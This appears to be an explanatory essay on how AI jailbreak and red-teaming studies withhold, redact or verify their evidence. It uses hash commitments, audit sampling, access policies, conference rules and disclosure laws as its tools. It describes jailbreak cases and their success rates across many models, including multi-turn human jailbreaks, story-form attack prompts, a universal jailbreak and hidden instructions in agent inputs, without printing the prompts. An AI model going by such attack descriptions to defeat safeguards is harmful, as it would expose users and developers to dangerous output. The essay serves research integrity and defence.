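When only reviewers can open the files, their access gives readers little information, because the published paper would look the same whether a reviewer read 200 answers or none. Reviewers could fix this with a short statement of how many answers they read, how they chose them and how many labels they disputed.

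### Access on request

Controlled access goes further than peer review because people can apply to see withheld material after publication. Owiredu-Ashley accepts such requests and offers summaries of two objectives to "verified AI safety researchers", but he doesn't explain who verifies them or how.

Bisconti and colleagues withhold all their prompts and answers. Researchers with a "legitimate scientific interest" can ask for more material, and the lab decides each case "solely at our discretion". In both studies, requests are decided by the people whose results an applicant might overturn. Neither paper reports whether anyone has applied or received anything, so a reader can't tell whether either system works.

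Icaro Lab's new results show why outside access matters. The team wrote 40 attack prompts as short stories, tried them on 26 models and reported an overall attack success rate of 71.3%. According to their captions, the table of results by model covers all 40 stories and three other tables cover only the ten that performed best. Yet all four give the same overall rate, apart from rounding.

The difference matters because the best ten stories would normally have a higher ASR than the full set. The rates for individual models don't show which set was used. Qwen3 Max's ASR of 94% fits neither set if each story had one answer. With 40 stories, 37 successes would be 92.5% and 38 would be 95%, while ten stories could only give multiples of 10%. The team may have collected several answers per story, or some labels may be missing.

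An approved applicant could resolve this quickly. The lab could also resolve it for everyone by publishing the labels without the stories, which would be safer than sending the stories to anyone.

Authors who offer access could make the offer more credible by publishing their criteria and a deadline for replying. They could also report how many people applied and how many they accepted. Where possible, someone else should decide who gets access, such as a university committee or the independent organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. Even an approved researcher can pass a file on, and every copy is another one to protect.

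### Removing the most dangerous part

Li, Han and colleagues released most of the attack data from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, but removed what they considered most dangerous. They work mainly at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The company's experienced red-teamers spent up to 30 minutes each trying to jailbreak models protected by new defences. Other people then reviewed the apparent successes, with GPT-4o as a final check.

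The public dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations in which an attack succeeded. The team deleted every model answer, along with many items about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Lawyers checked that the release complied with US export rules. The team argued that the remaining risk was low because other collections of handwritten jailbreaks were widely available.

Deleting the model's answers removes the text that would stay dangerous after a fix and leaves defenders with thousands of real prompts. But it reduces the usefulness of this collection more than it would for a collection of single prompts, because about 92% of the successful attacks on the main benchmark took more than one turn, and in such conversations a person often reacts to what the model has just written. Suppose a tester's third message is "Make the wings in step four wider." If a model gives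 only three steps when somebody replays the conversation, the message no longer makes sense. A failed replay may then mean only that the conversation took a different course.

The team's testers succeeded 685 times on the main benchmark, so at least 148 successful conversations, or 22%, are missing from the release. The team presumably removed most of them because of their content. If so, a filter that does well on the public dataset may not have been tested on many of the attacks that matter most. The dataset also contains no failed attempts, so nobody can recalculate the reported success rates from it.

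Authors can reduce these problems by marking each gap. An entry could give the category of harm, the number of turns, the labels and the reason for removal, without any of the text. Authors could replace a deleted answer with its length and a neutral summary, such as "gives three folding steps and asks about the paper". That would help readers follow the conversation, though they would have to trust the summary.

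### Committing to a text before publishing it

A researcher may want to keep a prompt secret during an embargo and prove later that she hasn't changed it. She can do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

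In the aeroplane test, the steps would be:

1. The tester puts her prompts, the model's answers and the labels in one file.
2. She generates a long random number, called a salt, and adds it to the file.
3. She calculates the file's hash and prints it in her paper, but keeps the file and the salt private.
4. When the embargo ends, she publishes the file with the salt.
5. Readers calculate the hash themselves and compare it with the one in the paper.

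In symbols, she publishes

$$c=H(r\,\|\,m)$$

where $m$ is the material, $r$ is the salt, $H$ is the hash function and the two bars mean that she joins $r$ and $m$ together.

Without the salt, other people could work out short or predictable material by guessing. Suppose she commits only to the number of successes in her 100 tests. There are 101 possible answers, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. A list of 50 labels, each a success or a failure, has $2^{50}$ possible versions, or about a quadrillion. A computer that tries ten billion a second would get through them in about 31 hours. With a random 256-bit salt, there are far too many combinations to try.

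A long attack prompt is harder to guess, but a salt is still useful. Without it, someone who has collected 1,000 prompts from the internet could hash each one and find out which ones the researcher used. A researcher who wants to release some items before others should hash each item separately with its own salt.

The hash proves that the file existed by the date of publication, provided she can't alter the date. It also proves that the file she later reveals is the same one. It doesn't prove that the contents are true, because she could invent all 100 answers, hash them and reveal them a year later, and the check would still succeed. She could also prepare several versions and reveal whichever looks best, unless she has to list all her hashes in one place at the start.

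Nothing forces someone who publishes a file's hash to reveal the file later, so she should name a release date or give a copy to someone who will release it. An accurate weapons procedure should never be released publicly, but a vetted researcher who receives the file under controlled access can still use the hash to check that it is the one behind the published results.

### Asking somebody else to check

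Sometimes the affected company can confirm a withheld result. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that revealed the width of an internal layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a detail OpenAI had kept secret. The paper omits the number at OpenAI's request but reports that the company confirmed it. This is strong evidence because OpenAI knew the right answer and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the attack's success.

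A jailbreak success rate is harder to confirm in this way, because the company may define harm differently and has an interest in a low figure. A company's reply to a disclosure can also be mistaken for confirmation. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged Wei and colleagues' work, but that doesn't mean they checked the success rates.

An independent auditor can instead read a random sample of the unredacted answers and compare her verdicts with the published labels. Suppose she reads 50 and finds no errors. As with a printed sample of 20 answers, the upper limit on the share of wrong labels, $e$, comes from

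$$(1-e)^{50}=0.05,\qquad e=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

She can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the labels are wrong. If she finds one error, the limit rises to about 9%.

The formula assumes a large collection, but the aeroplane test has only 100 labels, so a sample of 50 covers half of them. If the sample has no errors, she can be 95% confident that the whole set has at most four.

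Whether a 6% limit is good enough depends on the reported ASR. If it were 15%, it would be within about 6 points of the rate she would have found by reading everything. She would learn very little from the same audit about the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition, because every reported success could be false, or the true rate could be more than ten times higher. For such low rates, she should sample the successes and failures separately and read far more of the failures.

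The auditor has to draw the sample herself from a complete list, because the calculation no longer applies if the authors choose the 50 answers. The authors can rule out later changes to the items by publishing a hash of each one before she draws. The audit finds only the errors she can recognise, so an auditor without training in chemistry may accept the same wrong instructions that fooled the judge.

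### A redacted report in practice

In September 2026 Barton-Cooper published a report that combines several of these forms. It is about a universal jailbreak he had found a year earlier. He was about to release the code of a research tool when he realised that a few hours of changes would turn one of its prompts into an attack. He then spent months trying to reach the affected developers. Some fixed the problem, while others released new models that were still vulnerable.

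He tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers using StrongREJECT's instructions, and only a perfect score counted as a success. The attack success rate was between 84% and 100% on the nine most vulnerable models and zero on Anthropic's three newest models in the test.

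The report gives these rates with counts, along with results for unmodified requests, breakdowns by type of harm and the settings for every model. It withholds the prompt and marks each omission. He also tested which parts of the prompt mattered and found that one was important on nearly every model and another made no difference, but he identifies the parts only by number.

He printed the counts, so readers can check much of his arithmetic. He reports, for example, that Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate was 57 points higher for cyber requests than for the rest. With extended reasoning off, the model answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests and 35 of the other 150, a gap of 66 points. With it on, the model answered 19 and 26, a gap of 48 points. The two gaps average 57 points, which matches his figure.

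Readers can also see when a success rate depends on doubtful labels. With extended reasoning on, five attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared to succeed, but all five answers began with a refusal. A follow-up check found that two of the answers went on to give substantial help, while the other three may have been false alarms. An estimated 1% of the scored successes are doubtful in this way.

The report includes openings and section headings from several harmful answers, with the technical details removed. These are weak evidence of what the answers contained, as the Scots Gaelic replication showed, but they can still show that a label is questionable. One request was for a way to develop pathogens that attack the nervous system. The answer got a perfect score, but its title describes a protocol for a type of virus that is used to deliver gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease. The model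 may have answered a safer question than the one asked, but readers would need the full text to check.

A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but he judged that they still gave extensive, usable detail on especially risky topics. His judgement is better evidence of danger than the automated score, which doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. But without knowing how many answers he read or how he chose them, readers can't turn his judgement into an error rate or apply it to the other models.

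They also can't verify the jailbreak's success rates. Anyone with access to the models can rerun the unmodified requests, but reproducing the main results requires the missing prompt. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the prompt wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic has retired the model.

Barton-Cooper published partly because every technique in the prompt had already appeared in earlier work. Readers can look up the papers he cites, but they have to take his word that the prompt contains nothing else. He also recognised that naming the most vulnerable models could direct attackers to them, but decided that the public and the developers needed to know.

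Safety institutes and affected developers can apply for the unredacted version through a form that asks for their name, organisation and intended use. These are sensible groups to trust with a working jailbreak. But the offer doesn't mention university researchers, who have no stake in any of the models and might want to repeat the study. The author promises only that the material "may" be available, and he decides who gets it.

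Two small additions would have made the report easier to check. Barton-Cooper writes that his prompt slightly predates a similar one that another jailbreaker published independently. If he had published a salted hash of the prompt when he found it, he could now prove the date to anybody with access to the prompt. He could also have let SecureBio pick 50 random biological answers with perfect scores and report how many contained usable help. Readers could then have estimated how often the judge was right without seeing the answers.

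## What authors do and what conferences and laws require

Barton-Cooper decided for himself what to leave out of his report. Academics who submit papers to a conference must follow its rules on ethics and data, and the largest AI developers now also have to follow laws. The most detailed survey of what authors release covers a related field, AI agents that break into computers.

### A survey of hacking agents

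*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers that each present a program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses. In each program, a language model chooses and carries out the attack steps. The system's owner normally agrees to such a test, but anyone who obtains the program can use it against someone who hasn't agreed.

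In June 2026, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 results. Because Scopus misses many preprints, they also checked 186 papers that cite either of two early studies and kept 19 more. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits. They co-wrote five of the 54 papers they kept, including one of the two early studies.

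They coded each paper on eleven points, based on the Menlo Report (a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research) and on conference rules for 2026. Happe did the coding, two language models repeated it, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. The codes cover only what a paper reports, so a team that warned a company privately but didn't mention it counts as not having warned the company.

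The papers split evenly between releasing and withholding, with 27 on each side.

| What the authors did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Published the code | 21 |
| Printed offensive prompts without the full code | 6 |
| Withheld the code or restricted access, citing security | 4 |
| Released neither and gave no reason | 23 |

Some of the 23 teams in the last row may have kept their code private out of caution, but others may never have planned to share it, so "withholding" is a generous description.

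Happe and Cito found that 31 papers (57%) acknowledge that criminals could misuse the work, while only eight (15%) report a concrete precaution. They count three things as concrete: withholding material for a stated security reason, reporting a flaw to the company responsible, and giving defenders advice that is specific to attacks by language models. Four of the 27 withholding papers meet this standard, and in all four the only precaution was the withholding itself. Four of the 27 releasing papers also meet it, because they give specific advice. (The paper's introduction says that 15% offer targeted countermeasures for defenders, but half of those eight papers only withheld something.)

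Authors who withheld material were therefore no more likely to take a concrete precaution than authors who released it. They were less likely to acknowledge misuse at all; 12 of their papers did so, compared with 19 of the papers that released material. If general tips such as hardening a system count as countermeasures, seven of the withholding papers report one, compared with 11 of the releasing papers.

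Preprints released code or prompts more often than peer-reviewed papers. Of the 19 papers from the citation search, 13 (68%) did, against 14 of the 35 from Scopus (40%). Happe and Cito report that the difference isn't statistically significant. A standard test on these counts gives the same result, since a gap this large would appear about 9% of the time if both groups released material at the same rate.

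The counts also show a larger difference, between preprints and peer-reviewed papers, which the paper doesn't discuss. All four papers that cite security are preprints, so only two of the 19 preprints don't mention release, compared with 21 of the 35 peer-reviewed papers. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Peer review evidently didn't make these authors address release, though many of them published at small engineering conferences with little space, and one of the papers is only three pages long.

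Nine papers describe deliberately getting around a model's refusals, and none reports telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers treat such bypasses as a by-product of the work rather than as flaws to report.

### Counts closer to jailbreak research

These figures may not apply to jailbreak papers. A hacking agent is a large piece of software, but a jailbreak can be one paragraph, so printing an example may be enough to release the attack. A hacking agent also threatens computer owners, whereas a jailbreak defeats safeguards that a particular company can change. Happe and Cito also did not record whether authors published harmful answers, which rarely arise in their field.

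*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language-processing systems, published between 2019 and 2024. It found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them (51%) and no usable code for 36%, including papers with broken links or empty repositories. None of the 80 clearly states that its authors notified a vendor before publishing.

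Even this sample is mostly not about commercial chatbots. Lent and colleagues searched for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", and many of the papers they found attack older models such as BERT, which classify text rather than chat. Some attack models that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was no vendor to tell. But the papers that attack OpenAI's models don't mention notifying OpenAI either.

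Disclosing vulnerabilities is a more familiar practice in security research generally. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 papers (22%) mention it. Many of the others presumably had no vulnerability to disclose, so the figure isn't a compliance rate.

For jailbreaks, there is only rough evidence of how much authors publish. Fang and colleagues found official code for 22 of the 30 attacks they rebuilt (73%), but they chose papers that report results on one of two popular benchmarks, and researchers who use a shared benchmark may be more inclined to share code. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the JailbreakBench team's statement that code for most jailbreaks is public, but gives no count. Neither source shows how many authors publish prompts, answers or item-level labels. Researchers could find out by classifying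 a random sample of jailbreak papers by how much detail they publish, from headline rate to attack code.

Released code doesn't guarantee that others can repeat a result. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine methodological problems in 72 papers on language models from leading security and software conferences, and found at least one in every paper. One of the more common problems was failing to identify the exact model. Their own experiments showed that model versions sharing a name can differ in how well they resist jailbreaks, so a reader who runs the same prompts on another version may get a different success rate.

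### What conferences ask for

Conferences can require authors to include information they might otherwise leave out. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends that authors who have found a vulnerability say whom they have told about it, or give a plan and timeline for disclosure. If they decide not to tell anyone, they should explain why and what else they are doing to reduce harm.

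Owiredu-Ashley, who notified nobody, would pass this test because he explained that he had found nothing new. His case also shows a gap in such rules, because researchers may disagree about whether a familiar technique that works on a new model is a vulnerability or something already known.

Happe and Cito counted six security conferences that reserved the right in 2026 to reject papers that handled ethics inadequately. Two of them, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, required every paper to have a titled ethics section. Only USENIX Security firmly required authors to discuss mitigations. Four conferences wanted authors to notify vendors where applicable.

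Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX could reject even a provisionally accepted paper if its authors didn't publish their data and code, unless they had a satisfactory reason. USENIX's call for artifacts (its word for code, data and similar material) gave the example of zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the vendor hasn't had a chance to fix. Authors who used this excuse still had to share everything else.

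For 2027, USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, though one is "strongly encouraged". It still requires an appendix on open science. A team that withholds the prompts for a new jailbreak must therefore explain why, but it no longer has to discuss what harm the jailbreak might do. Reviewers can still ask for that discussion or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

Machine-learning and language-processing conferences have relied more on checklists. The table compares USENIX's rules with the 2024 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the 2025 checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-processing conferences. Both checklists may have changed since.

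| | USENIX Security 2027 | NeurIPS 2024 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Appendix recommended | Questions about ethics, social impact and safeguards | Question about whether the paper discusses risks |
| Notice to vendors | Left to the 2026 guidelines, which authors are encouraged to read | No question | No question |
| Data and code | Compulsory if they can be public | Encouraged | Questions about documentation and licences |
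| Withholding | Allowed for reasons such as "adversarial risk", which authors must explain | Allowed with a short justification | Allowed without a specific reason |

Authors can easily satisfy a checklist by releasing nothing. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024), a paper about a defence, reprints the NeurIPS questions with its answers. One question is whether authors have documented their new datasets, code or models. The paper answers "not applicable", which the instructions define as meaning that a paper releases none. This question covers the quality of a release, and a separate one covers access to code.

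### When the duty to share meets the duty to avoid harm

Lent and colleagues criticise the 36% of papers without usable code, because defenders then have to rebuild an attack before they can test against it. But they also describe limiting what one publishes as an established way to minimise harm. A paper that withholds its code could therefore reduce harm while making defenders' work harder. Their survey doesn't separate authors who withheld code for safety from authors who let a link break.

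USENIX deals with the conflict by letting authors cite adversarial risk to keep material out of the published paper, but they should still give it to the reviewers if at all possible. In the aeroplane test, the tester would send the reviewers her prompts and the model's eight folding steps, publish the 100 labels, and state in the appendix that the prompts still work on model A.

Under this procedure, authors submit their material through an anonymous link printed in the paper. USENIX also lets them post a preprint during review, so a careless team could expose its unredacted files through that link, as Liu and colleagues seem to have done.

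The call also leaves "adversarial risk" undefined. Almost any attack carries some risk, so an author could use the phrase to justify withholding a whole dataset when only a few items are dangerous. A reviewer can test the claim by asking how much risk would remain if the authors removed only those items or delayed release.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a preprint on instructions hidden in material that AI agents read, reports only aggregate rates because the team hasn't finished notifying the affected vendors. The team promises to withhold the dataset and attack details until every vendor has been notified and had a standard period to fix the problem. It sets no date, but a reviewer can assess this reason because it's clear what the team is waiting for. The team's plan after that is less clear, since in the same passage it praises the value of a public benchmark but offers the program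 that generates the attacks only to vetted researchers.

Happe and Cito doubt that ethics rules will have much effect, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. Their survey of 54 papers supports this doubt, since 24 of the 31 that acknowledge misuse report no concrete precaution. But most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the survey provides little evidence of how authors respond to those rules. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and advice for defenders, and authors to report bypassed refusals to the model's developer.

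### What the law lets developers leave out

A developer's safety report on its own model doesn't have to pass peer review. OpenAI could publish refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra without showing anyone outside the company the prompts used to measure them. Three sets of rules now govern parts of such reports, and all three allow a developer to withhold material for safety reasons. They differ on whether the developer has to explain why it withheld the material and on who can see it.

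| | What the public gets | Accepted grounds for removal | Must the developer explain? | Who has the full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as those grounds allow | The developer, for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | The safety protocol | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, legal confidentiality | No | The developer, until five years after the model's retirement; state officials on request |
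| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | No | The EU's AI Office |

Of the three texts, only California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers to justify their redactions publicly. A developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, unless the description would itself reveal what the redaction protects. But the law doesn't require the developer to file the unredacted document with the state, so normally nobody outside the company can compare the two versions.

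The duty to explain is also narrow, because it applies only to redactions. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and their results. A developer can leave every prompt, every answer and the number of tries out of a summary without redacting anything, and then does not have to explain the omissions. The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would usually not cover a company's figures on fraud or hate speech.

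The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on record-keeping. It would have required large developers to keep, but not publish, enough detail about their tests for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along Californian lines. The table therefore shows the June bill's requirements, and developers' final duties may be closer to California's.

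Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must give the regulator, the AI Office, a full report on each of these models, redacted only where national security law requires it, while the public may get a summary.

The code is unusual because it requires examples. The report to the regulator must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. Random choice prevents a company from picking five flattering answers. But even if an official reads all five and agrees with every label, the formula for an auditor's sample gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of wrong labels (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). The official can ask the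 company for more examples, and would have to do so to check a disputed success rate.

### Who gains from which number

An academic usually gains from a high attack success rate, because a paper that breaks every model gets more attention than one that finds a modest weakness. The poetry study's "18 times" figure, for example, spread more widely than its average of about five. A developer usually gains from a low rate on its own model, which reassures customers and regulators.

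For the same attack, a developer can truthfully report the success rate after one try per request, and an academic the much higher rate after ten. Using different judges to decide which attempts succeeded can widen the gap further.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warned that organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems, especially while there are no norms for disclosing them, and may spend too little on finding them. Redaction rules can't correct this, because they apply only to the results of tests a company has run.

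Authors don't always have the same incentives. A company that sells protection against attacks gains from alarming results, as critics of the poetry study pointed out. A developer may be happy to publish a high attack success rate for a competitor's model. An academic who depends on a company for early access to its models has a reason to soften criticism of them.

Academics and companies can also both cite safety as a reason to withhold the evidence. An outsider often can't tell whether that reason is sincere, but can more easily judge which details it covers. An attacker can use a working prompt, but learns almost nothing useful from the number of tries per request or the judge's error rate, so safety doesn't explain withholding those figures.
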